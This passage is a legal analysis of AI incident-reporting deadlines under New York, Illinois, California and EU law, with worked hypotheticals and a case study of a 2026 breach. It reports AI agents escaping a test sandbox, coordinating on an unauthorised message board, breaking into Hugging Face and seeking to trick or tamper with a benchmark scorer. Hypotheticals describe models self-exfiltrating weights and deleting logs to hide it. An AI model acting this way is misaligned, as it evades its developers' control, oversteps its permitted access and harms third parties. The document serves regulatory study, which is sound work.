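The awkward wording probably comes from how the act was put together. In the June text, both starting points concerned what the developer had learned, so joining them with "or" caused little trouble. The December memo replaced them with a determination. The final clause combines that determination with the reasonable belief from the June text, without ranking them.

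No court can settle the question before the duty begins in January. The state office that administers the act could settle it sooner, since the act allows it to adopt regulations. So far, the office's web page gives both starting points, according to the news report *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026), which mentions no rule for choosing between them.

### Three weeks from suspicion to confirmation

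Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer learns that a pump at a waterworks has burst and injured an engineer. The developer's logs show that a model escaped from its test environment during the night and sent commands to the pump minutes before the accident. The developer's staff suspect the model, but the pump was old and had failed before, so they want to rule out ordinary wear. At 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March, they confirm that the commands caused the accident.

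The logs and the timing are probably enough for a reasonable belief on 1 March. The determination comes on 22 March. The table assumes that all three state laws apply.

| State and reading | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York, if the earlier date applies | 1 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York, if the developer may wait for a determination | 22 March | 25 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | 1 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
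| California, if strong evidence counts as discovery | 1 March | 16 March |
| California, if discovery requires confirmation | 22 March | 6 April |

The two readings of New York's deadline differ by 21 days, more than the 12 days between a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one. If New York's developers may wait for a determination and California's may not, New York receives its report nine days after California, despite having the shorter deadline. New York's report would arrive later whenever confirmation takes more than 12 days, which it easily could in an investigation of a cyber incident.

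The deadline also depends on when the developer learned enough to start the 72 hours. If it had only a vague worry on 1 March, because the logs showed an escape at about the right time but not where the model had connected, its lawyers could fairly say that the 72 hours had not started. If staff found the connection to the pump at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, the report would be due at 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March in Illinois and, on the stricter reading, in New York. Neither reporting clause makes an exception for weekends.

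If the developer knows on 1 March that the model escaped but has heard nothing about the waterworks, none of the deadlines in the table has started, because the trigger includes an injury. Gluck writes that New York's standard requires action "even in the absence of confirmed harm". This is accurate if "confirmed" means "proven", since a deadline can start before the developer has proof that someone is hurt. But under three of the four triggers, the developer must have good reason to think someone is hurt before the deadline starts.

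The emergency deadline has a less clearly defined start. Both states copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which runs from when the developer "discovers" the risk, and neither added reasonable belief as a trigger. Suppose that in the waterworks case the escaped model still has access to other pumps. The ordinary report would be due on 4 March, based on a reasonable belief, but a developer that treated discovery as certainty could argue that its emergency warning was not due until 23 March. A court might well reject that argument, since a company can discover a risk without being sure of its cause, but legislators could have ruled it out by adding a few words to the emergency rule.

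In New York, the 24-hour warning does not replace the report to the state, according to Infobae's account of the state's web page. The clause could suggest that one call to the police is enough, because it makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the emergency rule.

### Correcting a report made in a hurry

A developer that files on 4 March will know less then than it will on 22 March, and both laws allow for this. The first report can be brief, and a developer that later discovers more "may file an amended report".

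In the waterworks case, the developer could report on 4 March that its model had probably caused an injury, and amend the report on 22 March to confirm it. If investigators had instead found that a worn valve was to blame, the developer could amend the report to say so. A mistaken first report carries little legal risk. New York prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that reports too late may face a civil penalty, so a company in doubt has good reason to file early.

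As in California, the developer doesn't have to amend its report, even if it learns that the incident was more serious than it first reported. If it finds on 15 March that the model had reached 40 other pumps, the state's files could still contain the original, badly outdated description. A new injury at another pump might count as a separate incident with its own deadline, but a wider danger without a new injury probably would not.

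New York could fix this without a new statute. The act allows the state office to consider additional reporting requirements, such as information after a critical safety incident. A rule requiring a second report after 30 days would fit that description. It is less clear whether the office could use the same power to restore the June triggers. The phrase "additional reporting" is broad, but a court might object if the office reinstated by regulation what the Legislature had repealed.

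### Illinois's version

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. The four triggers in its enacted text match New York's almost word for word, including the harm requirement in three of them.

Some summaries leave out the harm requirement. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide for compliance officers, lists unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and "any incident signaling a materially increased catastrophic risk" as reportable events. The guide omits the harm requirement from the first two. The third is only a condition of the deception trigger in the act, but the guide lists it as a separate trigger, which would cover almost every serious near miss. A developer that followed the guide would send Illinois many more reports than the act requires. It would be more serious if a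 legislator or journalist concluded from the guide that Illinois will be told about stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

Illinois's deadline is simpler than New York's. The 72 hours always start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer gains nothing by postponing a determination. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the deadline in the same way and adds that the developer must give the 24-hour warning separately. If a company plans to use one procedure for both states, it makes sense to build it around Illinois's deadline, since a report that meets it will also meet New York's on either reading.

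The remaining differences are smaller, but some could decide whether a state gets a report at all:

- **Recipients.** Illinois's Attorney General receives every report directly, while New York's office must consider forwarding reports to its Attorney General but does not have to.
- **Connection to the state.** New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If an unreleased model injured a technician at a laboratory in California and had no link to New York, the developer would owe New York nothing. Illinois's reporting clause has no such limit, though a court might hesitate to apply it to an event with no connection to Illinois.
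- **Smaller models.** Illinois encourages developers to report incidents with general-purpose models below the computing threshold, as California does. New York's act has no such provision.
- **Research exemptions.** New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Illinois does not exempt either.

New York and Illinois also differ from California in which federal reporting laws they could accept in place of their own. They would compare a federal deadline with 72 hours, so a federal law that allowed 15 days might satisfy California but neither of them. New York would also require developers to send it a copy of each incident report when they sent the original to the federal authorities. Illinois does not require copies, but it would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent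 audits.

### Start dates and the New York portal

Large developers in Illinois must report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, but they have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework, the document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and identify those incidents. The act sets no separate start date for incident reports, so that requirement begins when the act as a whole takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be misread on this point, because it begins a sentence with the 2028 date and then lists incident reports in the same sentence.

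Neither act expressly addresses incidents that happen before 1 January 2027 but are discovered later. If a model injures someone on 30 December 2026 and the developer learns of it on 2 January 2027, the reporting duty is in force by then, which suggests that the developer must report. The developer could argue that the duty was not in force when the injury happened. A prudent developer would report anyway, because the first filing is short.

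New York opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, Infobae reports. The Department of Financial Services' new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs it. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register there by 1 January, and DIGIT will receive incident reports through a secure portal. The public will also be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

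Registration and incident reporting apply to different groups of companies. Registration applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers generally, as The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A small company with a frontier model may therefore have to report an incident to an office with which it has never registered. Some news coverage blurs this distinction, such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which describes the whole law as applying to companies above the revenue threshold.

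Registration should make an emergency easier to handle. Each large developer must name three contacts, and the first is responsible for answering the office's questions about the act. If DIGIT receives a brief report at night, it will have a name and a number to call. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, but the statute provides for a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a year of these penalties would total less than 0.1% of revenue.

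DIGIT is also very new. Its first task would be the RAISE Act, including a way for developers to report critical safety incidents, according to a press release from Hochul's office in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. In September 2026, Hochul announced Marc Gilman's appointment as deputy director for the act. He was the office's first full-time hire, according to local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and the state expected DIGIT to add more staff in the following weeks and months.

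Staffing matters because the 72-hour deadline binds only the developer. DIGIT must review every incident report that a developer submits, but the act sets no deadline for that review. In the waterworks case, the developer could break the law by filing on 5 March, while DIGIT could lawfully leave a report that arrived on time unread until April.

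## The European Union's deadlines by type of harm

The European Union gives developers of the most capable AI models two, five, ten or 15 days to report an incident, depending on what the incident led to. The AI Act legally requires these developers to report incidents but sets no number of days for them. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign. Signatories probably have to report stolen model weights within five days, even if no one has been harmed. None of the three American states requires developers to report such a theft before it causes harm, unless it also involves a model deceiving its developer.

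### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The Act's reporting duties rest on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a client alert, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious, irreversible disruption;
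- someone infringes obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This threshold is much lower than the American definition of catastrophic risk. A single death is enough, and property damage does not have to approach $1 billion. If an escaped model destroyed $10 million worth of another company's data, California would normally receive no report, but the loss would very likely count as serious harm to property in the EU. For minor injuries, the American loss-of-control trigger is the lower threshold, since a broken wrist can meet it, while the EU requires serious harm to health.

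This is mostly a post-harm trigger, because the incident must have led to one of the outcomes. The partial exception is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which occurs as soon as someone breaks the law. If a model exposed thousands of medical records, the company responsible might have infringed its data protection obligations even if nobody misused the records. But this exception covers few of the dangers that most concern the American legislatures. For example, stealing a model's weights does not obviously infringe anyone's fundamental rights.

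Article 55 applies the definition to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. They report to the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

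The two articles do not fully match. Article 3(49) refers to incidents involving an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic software, while Article 55 binds the company that made the model inside that system. "Without undue delay" is also hard to apply. It clearly rules out delaying a report for months, but a company with a complicated incident could defend taking three days or three weeks.

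### The four tiers of the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the working groups that drafted its safety and security chapter. The table gives the deadlines for a signatory's initial report and, judging from the wording, whether each tier requires harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | Is harm necessary? |
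|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes, to the infrastructure, though not to people |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days | Probably not, beyond the breach itself |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health (mental or physical), property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes, except that an infringement is enough by itself |

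These are probably calendar days, since the chapter specifies "business days" elsewhere, such as in the deadline for sending the AI Office an updated safety document. The two-day deadline is therefore a day shorter than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow from 1 January 2027.

A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report stolen weights, so the tiers do not follow the gravity of the harm. The chapter gives no reason for this order. A plausible one is that an early report can do more good in the shorter tiers, because authorities may still be able to protect a damaged power grid or trace a stolen model. Article 73 of the Act, which governs a different group of companies, also has two-day, ten-day and 15-day limits, but no five-day limit.

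The two-day deadline applies to a disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a disruption can be serious if it creates an imminent threat to life, even if nobody has died. It is irreversible if operators cannot reliably restore the service without a long wait, for example because they must rebuild specialised equipment or have lost essential records. On that reading, the deadline would not apply to an AI-caused blackout that endangered hospital patients if engineers fixed it overnight, but it would apply if the blackout burned out a transformer that took a year to replace.

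All the deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define. A developer would have a fair case for more time if the incident had disabled its own systems, but a poor one if the investigation were just difficult, since the initial report can be incomplete. According to the chapter's preamble, small and medium-sized companies could also be exempted from some reporting commitments.

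### Stolen weights and models that copy themselves

Under the Code's glossary, exfiltration happens when an unauthorised person, or the model itself, gains access to the model's weights or related assets in secure storage or transfers them out of it. This covers an outside hacker, a dishonest employee and a model that copies itself to a rented server. The glossary also treats whatever follows the word "including" as the minimum that a term covers. Exfiltration follows that word in the Code's description of serious cybersecurity breaches, so it always counts as one, and a developer cannot argue that a particular theft was too minor.

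It is less clear whether a signatory must report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone. The Code's deadlines appear under the heading "serious incident reporting", and the Act's definitions in Article 3 prevail over any competing reading of the Code. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not include a theft without consequences. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that have already caused one of the outcomes listed there. Under that reading, a theft that led to serious property damage, for instance, would have to be reported within five days instead of 15.

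The better reading, however, is that the theft alone is enough to trigger the deadline. The sentence that sets the deadlines covers cases where the model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, so it treats the breach as an outcome, like a death, regardless of what the thief does next. The preamble also calls for a purposive interpretation focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a report that arrives only after a stolen model has hurt someone does little to reduce that risk. A signatory whose weights were stolen would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the glossary to stay silent.

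However, the Code cannot expand the Act's requirements. If Article 3(49) requires harm, a signatory that conceals a harmless theft breaks its commitment under the Code but perhaps not the law. The EU's pre-harm reporting trigger would then depend on a voluntary commitment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) is similarly cautious about the Act. It considers that OpenAI's July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

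The word "cyberattacks" in the same tier could, by contrast, be read too broadly, but the tier covers only attacks in which the model's involvement led to a breach. This excludes failed attacks and includes any that got into someone's systems, whether or not the victim can prove a loss. If every cyberattack involving a model counted as a serious breach, a developer might have to report each criminal who used its chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, and the AI Office would receive far too many reports.

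For incidents that have not yet caused harm, the Code sets deadlines only in cybersecurity. If a developer discovered that its model had given a user expert help with a biological weapon that nobody had yet released, none of the Code's tiers or California's triggers would clearly apply. The tiers also leave out deception. If a model deleted log entries to hide repeated failed attempts to copy its weights, the American states would very probably require a report under the deception trigger. The Code would not set a deadline unless the model had at least gained access to the weights.

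### When the clock starts

Each deadline runs from the moment a signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a developer reads about a factory accident in March but doesn't learn until May that its model had been controlling the machines, the 15 days start in May.

Each tier applies whether the developer has established a causal link between its model and the event or only suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The link can be indirect, so the developer of a model that wrote faulty software for a pump could have to report the flood that followed. Suspicion is enough only for the cause, so the wording does not clearly require a report if a developer suspects that a user has died but has no good evidence of a death. Illinois goes slightly further because its reasonable-belief standard covers the whole incident, including the injury.

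A developer could argue that it is not "aware" of its model's involvement while it only suspects it, so the reporting period does not start until an investigation is complete. In the waterworks case, where staff suspected the model on 1 March 2027 and confirmed its role on 22 March, a five-day report would then be due on 27 March instead of 6 March. As with waiting for a determination in New York, a company could delay the deadline by avoiding certainty. It makes more sense to start the period when the company knows the facts that make its suspicion reasonable.

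The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them or to the authorities. A developer whose escaped model damaged a factory would be more likely to hear about it under these rules than under the American statutes, whose reporting clauses contain no similar duty to search.

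### Near misses

The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss, but three of a signatory's other duties under the chapter involve near misses.

The most direct way for a near miss to reach the AI Office is through the Model Report, in which a signatory explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, and the chapter lists near misses involving the model, or a similar one, among the examples of such grounds. The update must state how and why the report has changed, so the AI Office would probably learn about a near miss that had seriously undermined the signatory's explanation.

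The AI Office might not learn about a near miss quickly. The developer should complete the update to its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the Office access within five business days of approving it. If a model nearly escaped on 1 March and the developer took six weeks to reassess the risks, the Office could first hear about it in late April. The first Model Report is due by the time a model goes on the market, so an unreleased model may have no report to update. A near miss with that model might still require the developer to update the report for a similar model it already sells.

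After near misses, a signatory may also have to reassess its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks across all its models. A full report on a serious incident must also include any related patterns found by monitoring, such as data on near misses. For example, if a model failed ten times to enter a power company's network and caused a blackout on its eleventh attempt, the developer would have to include the ten failures in its report. If the eleventh attempt had also failed, no incident report would have been required, because there would have been no serious incident.

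### A stolen copy and a burst pump

Suppose a signatory finds on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has copied its weights to a rented server. The copy has not hurt anyone or damaged anything. On the better reading of the five-day tier, the signatory must report by Saturday 6 March. The American states would normally require no report.

If security software interrupted the transfer, the deadline would depend on how far the model got, because the definition of exfiltration covers "access" as well as transfer. If the model had opened the weight files without permission before the software stopped it, the developer should probably still report within five days. If the software had refused it access to the storage, the event would be a near miss with no deadline. A developer can tell which happened from its own logs, without finding out whether anyone later came to harm.

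One accident can fall into several tiers. In the waterworks case, an escaped model sent commands to a pump, which then burst and injured an engineer. The developer had strong grounds for suspicion on 1 March. The table gives the deadline that each possible feature of the accident would create if the developer knew of that feature that day.

| Feature of the accident | Tier | Report due |
|---|---|---|
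| The damage stops the water supply, and repairs need specialised equipment with a long delivery time | 2 days | 3 March |
| The model broke into the waterworks' control system | 5 days | 6 March |
| The engineer has died | 10 days | 11 March |
| The engineer has a serious injury | 15 days | 16 March |

The chapter has no rule for an event that fits several tiers, but each tier sets its own deadline, so the earliest should apply. In the original case, the intrusion would make the report to the AI Office due on 6 March, two days after the reports to New York and Illinois and ten days before the report to California on the stricter reading of its law. If the water supply had also suffered lasting damage, the report to the AI Office would be due on 3 March, before any of the three state reports.

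The result would probably be reversed if the waterworks had given the model permission to run the pump during a trial, the model had ignored its limits, and the engineer had only bruised a hand. There would be no intrusion, because the model had permission. The American states would probably still require a report, because a loss of control had caused a bodily injury, but the EU probably would not, because a bruise is not serious harm to health.

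The table is harder to apply if the engineer dies later. If he dies on 12 March, a literal reading puts the ten-day deadline on 11 March, the day before his death, because the developer became aware of its model's involvement on 1 March. That can't have been intended, so it makes sense to count from when the developer knows about both the death and its model's connection to it. The developer should already have filed a report because of the intrusion, so it could add the death to that report.

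### Reports after the first

The Code requires follow-up reports, whereas in New York, Illinois and California amending the first report is optional. While a serious incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The signatory can leave the root-cause analysis for these later reports.

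In the copied-weights example, a developer that filed on 6 March would have to submit an intermediate report by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 10 April, the final report would be due by 9 June, 100 days after staff discovered the copy. The AI Office would have a basic warning on day 5 and the developer's full explanation by day 100. Staggered deadlines suit both emergency response and later investigation better than a single deadline.

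The developer largely controls when the 60 days begin. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The definition does not require those measures to have worked. A developer that never found the stolen copy might declare the incident resolved after improving its own security, and stop sending intermediate reports while someone else still had the copy. The AI Office could reasonably object that the systemic risk remained, but the chapter does not require the Office to agree before the developer declares the incident resolved.

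A developer can also cover similar incidents in one report. If the same fault let three models copy themselves within the five-day period, the developer could include all three incidents in the report on the first one, as long as it met the first deadline.

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the information the Code requires. The law firm act legal remarked that one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives several reports about one incident needs to know which is the latest and whether another is due.

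### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act gives providers of "high-risk AI systems" a different reporting duty. These systems are products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of an electricity network. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must immediately inform the Commission.

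A frontier model can be part of such a product. If a medical company builds a diagnostic tool on another company's model and the tool contributes to a death, the medical company might have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55. The national authority and the AI Office would have separate accounts of the same death, from companies with an incentive to blame each other.

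Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, gives the following limits:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" of EU law protecting individuals;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, so a company that understands on the first day what went wrong cannot wait until the fifteenth. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The outer limits run from awareness of the incident, whereas the Code's deadlines run from awareness of the model's involvement, so the period under Article 73 can start earlier. In some cases it starts when the deployer, the organisation using the system,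 becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that delayed telling the manufacturer about an accident could therefore leave the manufacturer less time to report.

Article 73 also sets a deadline for the government, whose market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification. New York's act sets no such deadline for its new office, and the Code's reporting commitment sets none for the AI Office.

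The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, the delay probably postpones incident reports too in practice. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 73 still shows the August 2026 date, so a provider should check the amended Act to confirm which date applies. The postponement concerns high-risk systems, and Article 55 still binds developers of the most capable models.

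The Act told the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft for consultation nearly eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and companies had until 7 November to comment (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The draft expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025). It also separates incidents that have caused harm from "AI hazards" that have not, as the OECD does. Because the Article 73 and Article 55 duties share the definition in Article 3(49), this separation makes it harder to argue that the definition covers a harmless theft. However, the guidance is written for a different group of companies and does not settle what the Code requires of those it covers.

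The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time it was detected, and the date the company realised it was reportable. An official could use these dates to identify delays. If a company detected an accident on 1 March and recorded 20 March as the day it realised it had to report, the official could ask what happened in between.

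In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes an incident involves one system, one failure and a simple chain of cause and effect. They cite pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. The criticism applies less to the Code, which covers incidents in which a model was directly or indirectly involved, even if it was not the sole cause. Two developers whose models jointly caused a blackout could both have to report it. But each would first need to notice its own model's part, normally without seeing the other's logs.

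### Developers that have not signed the Code

A developer that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55 if it provides a model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a developer may show compliance by other appropriate methods. It is not bound by the Code's four tiers, four-week updates or 60-day limit for a final report. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission would have to show that a particular delay was undue.

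The tiers would probably influence that judgement. If a non-signatory reported a death after 40 days, the Commission could point out that the developer's competitors had met a ten-day deadline. The developer could reply that it never agreed to that deadline and that its investigation needed the time. Either might prevail, depending on how soon the developer had useful information to report.

For non-signatories, the lack of a five-day tier matters more than the lack of precise deadlines. They have only the definition in Article 3(49), so a non-signatory whose weights are stolen has a strong argument that no serious incident has occurred if nothing else has happened yet. Whether a company signs can therefore determine whether the AI Office hears about a theft at all. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that met every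 deadline could still face questions about its conduct.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duty to report began a year before the Commission could enforce it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. The definition of a serious incident and the Code's deadlines did not change on that date, but the Commission can now investigate and fine a developer that does not report.

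The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not published the recipients' names, though its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. Monitoring matters for incident reporting because a company that does not watch how its model behaves will seldom learn of an incident.

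Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and any further information needed to show compliance with Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Regulators can therefore check a company's decision not to report, if they have some reason to ask. That decision is often a matter of judgement. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a September 2026 news report, says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers to take incident reports seriously.

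Signatories must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. A developer that decided in March 2027 that a breach was too minor to report could still have to produce its records and defend that decision in early 2032.

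## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 under each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with tools that let it act on a computer by itself. No published account mentions an injury, and California's Office of Emergency Services found that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI informed the European Commission, probably within a day of learning what its agents had done, but it is unclear whether this was a formal report under the AI Act. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have required a report.

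### From the first signs in May to the reports of August

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The problems began two months earlier, during training runs. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

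| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which began an unauthorised message board | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
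| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service that they had taken over | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this until later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
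| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the breach |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

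On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its models as the source of the attack. That first statement did not mention the events of May and June. OpenAI disclosed the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis.

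Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report, explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. Because different people at OpenAI knew about different events, it is hard to say when the company as a whole "discovered" anything.

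### What METR and Redwood were able to examine

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack in its July statement as an attempt to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gave a similar explanation in September.

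From the agents' recorded reasoning, the investigators concluded that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Within four hours of starting the new message board, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They then worried that the scorer would disqualify them for cheating. The press account is partly right, because some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's August post adds that the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

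The agent's motive matters for California's deception trigger because an agent trying to make its cheating look legitimate has a much stronger reason to falsify records than one trying only to get an answer.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity. Mission Local gives the window as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt, one of the investigators, says virtually all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope.

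Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not assess its safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or how well the company had investigated. They took no payment. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The public therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's word for what happened in May and June. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader called the terms "extremely restrictive" and blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for them.

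### Why three of California's triggers did not apply

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told the site that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither quoted statement discusses each of the four triggers.

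The weights trigger and the loss-of-control trigger do not apply because both require death or bodily injury. The breach was otherwise a clear loss of control, since the agents acted outside their limits for days, against another company, without OpenAI's knowledge. If the same attack had broken a technician's finger, OpenAI would have had to report it.

The breach does not meet the catastrophic-harm trigger on the narrow reading, because nobody has published a damage estimate anywhere near $1 billion. The attack does resemble two of the routes in the definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control.

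The broad reading requires only that some harm came from a danger that could foreseeably have caused $1 billion of harm. Hugging Face supplies models and data to many other companies, so an intruder who controlled its servers might have been able to tamper with files those companies later used. On 13 July, agents modified one of its private code repositories, though the change never reached the live service. The argument is not absurd, but it depends on a long chain of further events, whereas the act refers to a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

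The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit the deception in question. The other three triggers also apply during safety tests. Some press coverage overstates the exclusion and so gives a different reason for the state's finding. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

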